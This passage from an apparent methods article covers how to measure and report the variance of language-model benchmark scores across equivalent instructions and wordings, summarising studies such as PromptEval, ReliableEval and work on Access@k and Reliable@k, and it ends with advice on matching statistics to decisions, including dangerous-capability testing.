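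Five points is an assumption, and some tasks need far fewer instructions. Maia Polo and colleagues ran 15 open models on MMLU under 100 templates. For most models, the best and worst templates for a subject differed by about 10 points on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected range of 100 scores is about five standard deviations, which puts σ at about 2 points. Four templates would then give a standard error of 1 point. When scores were averaged over all 57 subjects, the gaps between templates were small enough that Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first under every template.

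Comparing two models on the same instructions can also reduce the number of instructions needed. If each model's scores have a standard deviation of 5 points across instructions, and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.8, ten instructions give a standard error of 1 point for the gap between their mean scores. With no correlation, the same standard error takes 50 instructions.

All of this assumes independent draws. Suppose that the 25 instructions are really five paraphrases each of five originals, and that the variance of 25 squared points splits into 16 between originals and 9 between paraphrases of the same original. The standard error is

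√(16 ÷ 5 + 9 ÷ 25) ≈ 1.9 points,

nearly double the figure for independent instructions. If all 25 were paraphrases of one original, it would be 4.0 points, hardly better than using a single instruction. Writing new originals is therefore worth much more than paraphrasing the same one again.

### How many for a variance

Estimating the spread takes more instructions than estimating the average. If scores follow a bell curve and the k instructions have a sample standard deviation of s, the 95% confidence interval for σ runs from

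s√((k − 1) ÷ b) to s√((k − 1) ÷ a),

where a and b are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For five instructions, a is 0.484 and b is 11.14. The table assumes that σ is 5 points in the second column and that s is 5 points in the third.

| Instructions | Standard error of the average (points) | 95% interval for σ (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | 3.0 to 14.4 |
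| 10 | 1.6 | 3.4 to 9.1 |
| 25 | 1.0 | 3.9 to 7.0 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 4.4 to 5.8 |

With five instructions, the highest plausible standard deviation (σ) is almost five times the lowest, and the highest plausible variance is 23 times the lowest. The ranges are this wide because five scores have only four independent deviations from their mean, and squaring gives the largest deviation most of the weight. If two models were tested on separate sets of five instructions, their standard deviations would have to differ by a factor of about 3.1 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

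Five instructions per task can still be enough to estimate a model's average spread over many tasks. CIF-Bench's 150 tasks would provide 600 degrees of freedom. If the spread were similar on every task and the instructions were independent, that would be enough to estimate a model's typical σ to within about 6%.

The main weakness of these intervals is that they assume scores follow a bell curve. If 4% of reasonable wordings make a model's score collapse, a set of five drawn at random will contain none of them 82% of the time (0.96⁵), and the evaluator will report a small spread and miss the problem. An evaluator needs 74 instructions to have a 95% chance of including at least one of these wordings.

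### A different instruction for each item

Running every item under 25 instructions costs 25 times as much as an ordinary test. *Instance-level Randomization* gets more out of each run:

1. For every item, draw an instruction at random from the set. Do the same for any other setting that could affect the score, such as the worked examples, the prompt format and the option labels.
2. Run the benchmark and calculate the average score.
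3. Repeat with new draws and average the runs.

In the earlier notation, one run with a single instruction on a fixed set of n items has a variance of W + (C + E)/n, where W comes from the instruction's effect on all items alike, C from its effects on particular items and E from chance. If every item has its own instruction, W is also divided by n, and the variance becomes (W + C + E)/n. With 100 items, a W of 0.0025 (a standard deviation of 5 points) and a C + E of 0.07, giving each item its own instruction lowers the standard deviation of one run from 5.7 points to 2.7. An evaluator using one instruction per run would need between four and five runs to match that.

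This calculation assumes a large set of instructions. With only five, the average describes those five well, but the uncertainty about the wordings left out is still W/5, or 2.2 points here. The method also gives no usable score for any single instruction, so it estimates the average but not the spread.

In the paper's experiments, reducing the standard deviation of the average score to 0.02 took about 6.5 runs with earlier methods and about 3 with the new one. Some of that saving came from varying several settings at once instead of one, and the effect for task descriptions alone was smaller. The paper calculates the probability of ranking two models in the wrong order as a function of the true gap between them, and reports the area under that curve. Randomizing the description for each item reduced the area by 15% on HellaSwag, 23% on MMLU-Pro and 27% on Winogrande and BIG-bench Hard. If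 scores are normally distributed, the area is proportional to the standard deviation of the measured gap between the models, so these reductions correspond to roughly 28% to 47% fewer runs. The results come from only four models, and the analysis assumes that the effects of different settings are independent, which the researchers acknowledge may be wrong.

### Estimating the distribution from a partial table

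PromptEval, the method of Maia Polo and colleagues, does estimate a score for each instruction, although it runs only a small part of the table of instructions and items. It works as follows:

1. Choose which cells of the table to run, so that every instruction gets about the same number of items and every item about the same number of instructions.
2. Fit a model in which instruction i has a quality θᵢ and item j has a difficulty βⱼ:

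   P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ)).

3. Estimate each instruction's score from its observed marks and, for the items it was not run on, the model's predicted probabilities.
4. Put the estimated scores in order and read off the median or any other percentile.

For an item with a difficulty of 0, an instruction with a quality of 1 has a 73% chance of success and one with a quality of 0.5 has a 62% chance. Suppose an instruction gets three of four tested items right, and the model predicts an average of 66% on the other 96. Its estimated score is 0.04 × 75% + 0.96 × 66% ≈ 66.4%, so nearly all of the estimate comes from the predictions.

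In PromptEval's tests on BIG-bench Hard, which used 136 to 188 instructions per task, the smallest budget was 200 replies, or one or two items per instruction. With so few items, an instruction's raw average would nearly always be 0%, 50% or 100%. PromptEval therefore also uses results from other instruction-item pairs to estimate each instruction's score. Its better versions add features of each prompt's text, so that similar prompts get similar estimates. Maia Polo and colleagues report that these versions could accurately estimate the median score across instructions from 200 replies, usually less than a hundredth of the number needed to test every instruction on every item. Estimating the extremes took more data, so anyone who wants the worst case needs a larger budget.

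They also prove that the estimates approach the true distribution as the numbers of instructions and items grow, if the statistical model is correct. The model has no term for an instruction that helps with some items and hurts with others, although such interactions are common. The estimate of an instruction's average score may still be accurate, because errors on individual items can cancel. Estimates of how many answers flip would not be accurate, so an evaluator who wants those still needs complete rows of the table.

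### Estimating how many prompts a benchmark needs

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, estimate the number of prompts from data instead of assuming a value for σ. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a tolerable error and a tolerable chance of exceeding it. They suggest 0.01 (one percentage point) and 10%.
2. Define the set of prompts that preserve the meaning, including changes of format and worked examples as well as wording.
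3. Run one reference model on a large number of these prompts, such as 100, and treat its average as the truth. Then take many smaller subsets of each size and find the smallest size at which nearly all the subsets' averages fall within the tolerable error.
4. Run every model on that number of randomly chosen prompts and report the median and spread.

They applied this to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on MMLU, GPQA-Diamond and the factual test SimpleQA. The models' score distributions often overlapped, so someone could have picked a prompt to support a preferred ranking. The number of prompts needed depended on both the benchmark and the model. Llama-3.1-8B needed at least as many as Llama-3.3-70B, and Lior and colleagues suggest using small models, which cost less to run, to estimate how many prompts large ones need. But this comparison covers only one pair of models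 from one family, and a reference model whose scores vary less across prompts than the other models' scores would give too low an estimate.

The procedure can also underestimate the number of prompts needed when σ is large, because it draws the subsets from the same 100 prompts whose average it treats as the true value. A subset of 90 necessarily has nearly the same average as all 100. In step 3, "nearly all" means 95% of subsets. With a σ of 5 points, the procedure gives about 50 prompts, while the ordinary formula, which assumes an unlimited supply of prompts, gives 96. With a σ of 2 points, the two answers are 14 and 16, so the underestimate is small.

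The definition of a reliable evaluation applies the same tolerance of 0.01 to the variance as to the average, so it guarantees almost nothing about the variance. A standard deviation of 5 points is a variance of 0.0025, so even an estimate of zero would be within the tolerance. The method is useful for averages, but the chi-squared interval better shows how precisely the spread is known.

### Whether the best instruction stays best

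A developer may want the best instruction rather than an average. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, tested whether the same prompt ranks first when an evaluation is repeated. They wrote 20 prompts by hand for each of two benchmarks, MMLU and the mathematics test GSM8K, and ranked them on three open models with about 4 to 7 billion parameters. Each repeat used a new random subset of items and greedy decoding. The table shows the results for subsets of 200 items.

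| Model | Benchmark | Average Spearman correlation between repeats | Different winners in five repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 0.88 | 3 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 0.60 | 5 |
| Phi-3-mini | GSM8K | 0.91 | 3 |
| Phi-3-mini | MMLU | 0.82 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 0.67 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 0.86 | 4 |

The overall order of the prompts was fairly stable in most rows, but the top-scoring prompt was never stable. Du and colleagues explain that bad prompts are easy to identify, while the good ones are nearly tied. If two prompts get different marks on 15% of 200 items, the gap between their scores has a standard error of √(0.15 ÷ 200) ≈ 2.7 points, so 200 items can't reliably order prompts that are a point or two apart. Because the good prompts are so close, picking the wrong one often lowers the score only slightly.

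Du and colleagues say that MMLU rankings were more stable than GSM8K rankings, but their figures show this only for Qwen. Qwen's GSM8K results are also suspect. When they chose a prompt using four repeats and tested it on the fifth, accuracy averaged 31% with a standard deviation of 16 points. Sampling 200 items should produce a standard deviation of only about 3 points, so something else probably changed between the repeats.

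One proposed rule is to choose the prompt with the highest *lower confidence bound*, which is its average score minus its standard error over the repeats. This penalises prompts with erratic scores. Across the 18 combinations of model, benchmark and subset size, the rule did better than choosing the highest average in six, worse in four and the same in eight. These results are too evenly split to recommend the rule strongly.

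Whatever the selection rule, the chosen instruction's score on the items used to choose it will be too high on average. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, calls tuning and reporting on the same items one of the most consequential mistakes in this kind of work. It suggests exploring with two to five items, tuning on 70–80% of the rest of the benchmark, and keeping 20–30% for the final score. On GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions, that would leave 40 to 60 for the final score, with a standard error of six or seven points for a model that gets 70% right. The guidance calls these shares a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of items matters more.

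### What to publish

| Information | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| The full text of every instruction, with any worked examples | Rerun the test and judge whether the instructions are equivalent |
| Who or what wrote them, how many were rejected, and why | Decide which other wordings the result covers |
| The items, and whether anyone tuned a prompt on them | Check for a score inflated by selection |
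| Model version, temperature, reasoning effort, length limit and number of repeats | Separate wording from chance and settings |
| The scorer, including a judge's own prompt, and the share of replies it could not read | Tell wrong answers from formatting failures |
| The aggregation rule, such as the mean or worst case, and the order of averaging | Compare the figure with others of the same kind |
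| The score for each instruction on each task | Calculate any other measure of spread |

A short summary might read: "The model scored 70.0% on average over 25 independently written instructions, with a standard deviation of 5.0 points (95% interval 3.9 to 7.0) and a lowest score of 58%." Publishing the mark for each item under each instruction would be better, because readers could then count how often an item's mark changes between instructions.

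Official guidance covers much of this list. The US standards agency NIST released draft guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on that draft in July. The Network tells evaluators to record prompt templates, model settings, scoring rules and software versions, to keep full logs, and to report standard errors or confidence intervals. It also recommends several trials per item, but repeating an identical prompt measures chance variation. Its guidance does not advise running several equivalent instructions and reporting the spread, so an evaluator who follows all of it could still publish a score that depends on the wording of one instruction.

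Few published results meet even the basic requirements. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce the result, such as the prompt template or temperature. Their count depends on what public databases record, so it may treat settings as missing when a developer published them elsewhere. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

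## What low and high variance tell an evaluator

Suppose a model's score on one task has a standard deviation of one point across 25 instructions. The model may perform equally well with every wording, but a small standard deviation can have other explanations, and so can a large one. An evaluator can check each explanation.

### Explanations for low variance

| Explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
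|---|---|---|
| The model is stable | Follow each item's answer and mark across varied instructions | Few items change, and the average is far from 0%, guessing level and 100% |
| The scores have little room to vary | Test easier or harder items of the same kind | The spread grows |
| The instructions are nearly identical | Add instructions from people who have not seen the originals | The spread grows |
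| Flips cancel out | Count the items whose mark changes | Many marks change while the average stays the same |

A *floor effect* occurs when a test is so hard that nearly every score is at the bottom of the scale. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, the small model Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.0% on SimpleQA, both on the original questions and on average over the paraphrases. Although its accuracy was steady, on about 9% of questions its usual response to the paraphrases got a different label from its response to the original. Since it had no correct answers, it must have been switching between a wrong answer and no answer.

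On a multiple-choice test, the floor is the score expected from guessing. A model that guesses on 1,000 four-option items will score about 25% under every instruction, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points (√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 1,000)). Yet for any two instructions, it will answer about 37.5% of the items correctly under one and incorrectly under the other.

In the opposite case, a *ceiling effect*, the items are so easy that a model gets nearly all of them right under any reasonable wording. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that this kind of stability is real. They tested nine models on 100 items from each of six datasets, under 24 configurations that varied the paraphrase, worked examples, temperature and stray text. On IMDB film reviews, the models scored 95–97% and gave the same answer under all 24 configurations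 on 81–94% of items. If a model with a 96% success rate made its errors independently across configurations, it would get all 24 right on only 0.96²⁴ ≈ 38% of items.

Comparing consistency with this baseline shows whether a model is steadier than its accuracy alone would imply. The test is easy to pass, though, because if some items are harder than others, errors will cluster on the hard ones, and consistency will be above the baseline even if wording affects those items a great deal.

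Two models can have similar accuracy but differ widely in consistency, so measuring accuracy doesn't remove the need to measure robustness. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of items and the smaller one on 56%. With 100 items, that 22-point gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that researchers may not need to measure robustness so much, because accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency over all models and datasets. But the datasets range from film reviews to graduate-level science, so that figure mostly reflects large differences in difficulty.

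A ceiling can also hide differences between models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are near the highest level achieved and too close together to tell apart. By the paper's index, 29 of 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. The paper notes that saturation can mean either that models have mastered the task or that the benchmark can no longer detect differences between them.

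Their count is probably too high, because their standard errors use the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself. For a score of 90% on 1,000 items, this gives a standard error of 5.3 points instead of 0.9. They chose the square root to stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, but it makes real score gaps look like noise. When they used the full number of items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five saturation categories.

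An evaluator who finds low variance can check whether the instructions are too similar by running them on a model known from earlier tests to be sensitive to wording. If that model's scores also hardly vary, the low variance is probably due to the similarity of the instructions.

Labels on individual questions can change without changing the overall score. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Qwen3-1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA both on the original questions and by majority vote over the paraphrases, but the original and majority labels differed on 23% of questions. Some of these differences may have been between a wrong answer and no answer.

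### Explanations for high variance

| Explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| There are too few items | Calculate the spread that scattered flips alone would cause | The observed spread is no larger |
| The scorer misreads answers | Read replies from the lowest-scoring instructions and score them another way | Correct answers had been marked wrong, and the spread shrinks |
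| Some instructions are unclear or change the task | Ask people who have not seen the scores whether the same replies are correct under each | They reject some instructions, and the spread shrinks without them |
| The model is unstable | Rule out the other explanations, then repeat identical prompts | The spread remains and is larger than the variation between repeats |

An evaluator can use the flip rate to check whether high variance comes from having too few items. Suppose two random instructions lead to different marks on 10% of items. The average variance per item is then 0.05, and if the flips are independent, the standard deviation of the score on n items is √(0.05 ÷ n). That is 4.1 points for 30 items and 0.7 points for 1,000. An observed standard deviation of four points would be unremarkable on the 30-item test, but on the 1,000-item test it would be strong evidence that some instructions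 raise or lower the whole score.

Repeating each prompt adds little precision to an overall score when most items give the same result every time. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of programming tests, found that models got the same result, pass or fail, on all five runs for about 80% of problems. For the median model, unlimited repeats would have narrowed the score's confidence interval by at most 14%.

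Misread answers are a common risk because many benchmarks depend on an exact form of reply. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks and found that 81% used exact matching for at least part of the scoring. About 21% required a structured format such as JSON, which can itself be difficult for a model. They recommend testing the formatting skill separately and allowing retries, so that a formatting failure doesn't count as a failure at the task.

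Unclear instructions and wrong reference answers are among the faults that can make a benchmark appear to test something other than what it does. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents, partly on τ-bench, a customer service simulation. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of its original 50 airline tasks, including wrong reference answers and ambiguous specifications. Excluding these tasks raised the agents' accuracy and made their stated confidence match their results better. It did not reliably improve their consistency or robustness, so faulty tasks were probably not the main reason for their instability.

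### How many questions depend on their wording

Several of these checks require marks for individual items. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) build a set of measures from such marks in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*. They reword the questions but keep the instruction fixed, so their results do not measure the spread across instructions.

Their basic measure is a question's *accessibility*, A, which is the share of its equivalent wordings that a model answers correctly. Two further measures describe what happens when the model receives k randomly chosen wordings of a question:

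Access@k = average over questions of 1 − (1 − A)ᵏ

Reliable@k = average over questions of Aᵏ

Access@k is the probability that at least one of the k answers is right, and Reliable@k is the probability that all k are. The two invented models below have the same average.

| Model | Accessibility | Average | Access@5 | Reliable@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 on 60% of questions, 0 on the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% |
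| B | 0.6 on every question | 60% | 99% | 8% |

Model B is better for someone who can recognise a wrong answer and ask again. Model A is better for someone who needs a correct answer every time they ask the same question, as long as they know which questions it can handle.

Faghih and colleagues tested more than twenty models on six benchmarks, with 18 to 21 models on each. GPT-4.1-mini reworded the questions. The researchers discarded any rewording that shared more than 80% of its words with the original, and other models checked that the rest had the same meaning. The median number of wordings per question was 7 to 10, depending on the benchmark. The table gives the median over models.

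| Benchmark | Accuracy on original wording | Right under every wording | Right under at least one | Depends on wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 49.3% | 18.5% | 76.6% | 55.0% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 70.6% | 46.1% | 87.2% | 37.0% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 84.0% | 68.9% | 93.4% | 23.6% |
| BFCL (use of software tools) | 74.2% | 58.2% | 84.1% | 23.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% | 19.7% |
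| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 2.9% | 0.5% | 6.5% | 6.0% |

SimpleQA appears to be the most stable benchmark only because of a floor effect. A typical model got 6.5% of SimpleQA questions right under at least one wording, and it got roughly nine in ten of those wrong under another. On GSM8K, about two in ten of the questions a typical model got right under one wording were wrong under another.

The last column reflects more than sensitivity to wording. Guessing inflates it, as it can inflate Brittlebench's ratio. On a four-option MMLU question, a model that guesses independently under seven wordings has an 87% chance of getting some right and some wrong. On GSM8K, human annotators disagreed with the automatic meaning check on 2.3% of pairs. If those rewordings were faulty, about one question in seven would have at least one faulty rewording. Rerunning identical prompts on GSM8K also changed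 1.2–2.3% of marks, even with greedy decoding. These problems could explain a good part of the 20% on GSM8K, but probably not most of the 55% on TruthfulQA. However, untested wordings might reveal more questions on which a model is inconsistent.

Faghih and colleagues then looked at 118 pairs of models whose average accessibility differed by at most two points. In 53% of these pairs, one model had the higher Access@5 and the other had the higher Reliable@5. This sounds more surprising than it is. For two attempts,

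[1 − (1 − A)²] + A² = 2A,

so if two models have exactly the same average, the one with the higher Access@2 must have the lower Reliable@2. Reversals are therefore to be expected among models that are nearly tied.

The size of the reversals matters more, and most were small. Both gaps were larger than two points in only 11 of the 118 pairs. The largest reversal was on MMLU, between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, whose averages were within 0.1 points of each other. Llama-3-8B was 10.0 points higher on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points lower on Access@5. When two models' averages are further apart, accuracy is a fairly good guide to which one is more dependable. Kendall's τ between accuracy and the share of questions answered correctly under every wording was 0.83 to 0.93, depending on the benchmark.

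The study also tested whether rewording a question changes the correctness of answers more than repeating the same wording does. Four models answered questions from three benchmarks, with seven wordings per question and five replies to each wording at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than two answers to the same wording. For Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% for different wordings and 6.6% for the same wording. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on SimpleQA, where the model got only about 1% of questions right, so correctness had little room to vary.

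Using five wordings instead of repeating one five times lowered Reliable@5 by 0.5 to 11.3 points and raised Access@5 by 1.1 to 9.7 points. An evaluator who only repeats the same prompt will therefore tend to overestimate how reliable a model is for users who phrase things differently, and underestimate what it can do on its best attempt.

A change to a model can also raise its accuracy while making it less dependable across wordings. When Faghih and colleagues switched on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode, its MMLU accuracy rose by 6.2 points, but the share of questions it got right under every wording fell by 4.4 points.

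The same formulas work for instructions if A is the share of instructions under which a model gets an item right. But the results could be quite different, because a bad instruction affects many items at once.

### Stable scores can still measure the wrong thing

In testing, *reliability* means that equivalent versions of a test give the same person about the same score, and *validity* means that the test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which discusses language models in psychology research, describes sensitivity to surface wording as a failure of reliability across equivalent versions, called *parallel-forms reliability*.

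Low variance is at most evidence of reliability. A model that repeats the same misconception under every instruction is consistent but always wrong. The error can also be in the benchmark. If a reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly under every instruction scores zero on that question each time, with no variance. Ulurmak and Kurban describe another case, in which a benchmark reproduces the same score but leaves out much of the ability it is meant to cover.

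Bean and colleagues give an example from AIME, a mathematics competition that does not allow calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model could do well on AIME under every instruction and still fail on similar problems with larger numbers. Rewording the instructions would not reveal this weakness.

Their review uses the term *construct validity* for how well a score supports claims about the ability of interest. Of the 445 articles, 53.4% presented some evidence of it. Most defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that what was measured had many possible definitions or no clear one. These percentages are approximate, since two reviewers who coded the same 46 articles agreed only moderately (a chance-corrected score of 0.52, where 1 is perfect).

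Bean and colleagues use GSM8K as their worked example. The paper that introduced GSM8K presents it as a test of informal reasoning, but its problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. A model might get the same problems wrong under every instruction because it multiplies badly. To find out, an evaluator would have to read the errors and sort them by cause, or test arithmetic separately. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of school mathematics but that claims about logical reasoning need more support.

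Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a score is evidence of ability only if the evaluator has a theory of what the ability is. Ordinary averaging assumes that a score is true ability plus random error. For language models, they propose

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ,

where φᵢ is the score on question i, θᵢ is the model's ability on that question, and εᵢ is random error. The other terms are systematic shifts caused by the phrasing xᵢ, settings such as temperature h, and context c. The dots stand for further influences.

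To estimate θᵢ from a set of phrasings, Jo and Wilson assume that s(xᵢ) averages zero over all the natural ways to ask the question. A normal benchmark has only one phrasing per question, and the same people usually wrote all the phrasings. Their style may, for example, raise a model's score by three points on every question, and the average would then be three points too high whether the benchmark has 100 items or 10,000.

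Using seven open language models, Jo and Wilson also showed that the theory can change the conclusion even when the answers stay the same. They used eight tasks, including one on film recommendations, with the instruction sets from Mizrahi and colleagues. One statistical model had no skill for world knowledge, so poor film recommendations could only be attributed to weak social reasoning. Another included world knowledge, and its estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher. Both statistical models adjusted for sensitivity to wording, so that adjustment could not settle which skill was weak.

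The assumption that wording effects average to zero is partly a definition of ability as average performance over natural phrasings. This definition is sensible for predicting everyday results, but an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do at its best needs a different definition and statistic.

### Matching the statistic to the decision

| Decision | Suitable statistic | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
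| Predicting what ordinary users will get | Average, giving common wordings more weight | It hides users whose wordings work badly |
| Running a service with no one checking the output | Worst score, or the share of items right under every wording | Untested wordings may do worse |
| Using the model where a check can catch failures and retry | Access@k | The check may accept wrong answers |
| Finding out whether a model has a dangerous ability | Best result over many wordings and attempts | The search may miss a wording that works |

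An evaluator can reach opposite conclusions about a model depending on whether they use its maximum or average score across instructions. On the rhyming task in the study by Mizrahi and colleagues, Falcon-7B-Instruct tied with Vicuna-13B for the highest maximum score among 16 models but averaged only 17%. It might suit a product with one fixed instruction, but not one where users write their own, unless the low average comes from a scoring problem.

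A high average score can be misleading for a service that has to be dependable. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person can review its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone. The average is even more misleading when a job needs several correct steps. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time.

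Rabanser and colleagues' measure of robustness to wording would not be enough for this decision. It divides an agent's accuracy on paraphrased instructions by its accuracy on the originals and caps the result at 1. An agent that solved 13 of the 26 τ-bench tasks under the original instructions and only the other 13 under the paraphrases would get a perfect 1, even though it solved no task under both. They do report safety separately from overall reliability, so that averaging can't hide rare but severe harm.

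When retries are practical, the average number of attempts also matters. A question with an accessibility of 0.5 takes two attempts on average, and one with 0.1 takes ten. On BFCL, Faghih and colleagues calculated that Qwen3-1.7B would need 1.92 attempts per solvable question and GPT-5.4-Mini 1.50, although their average accessibility was nearly equal. Qwen3-1.7B could solve more of the questions but would need about 28% more attempts per solvable question.

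The best case is the right statistic for a dangerous ability because one success may be enough to cause harm, and a person who wants the answer can keep rewording the request. An average of 2% could look negligible even if it comes from one wording that works every time. Bean and colleagues describe a study in which repeated trials showed that a model's highest scores came from replies it rarely produced, so the model could do the tasks but usually didn't.

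An evaluator who measures a model's best case should guard against luck. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions has an Access@5 of 1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 76%, so a high value on a multiple-choice test is poor evidence of dangerous knowledge. Tasks that are hard to complete by chance give better evidence, and the evaluator should retest any successful wording on new items.

Failing to find an ability is also limited evidence that the model lacks it. If 100 randomly chosen wordings all fail, about 3% of wordings could still work (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), and a determined user would not choose wordings at random. The evaluator also has to read the failed replies, because a model that refuses every request gets the same zero score, with no variance, as a model that tries and cannot do the task. A refusal is not evidence that the model lacks the ability.
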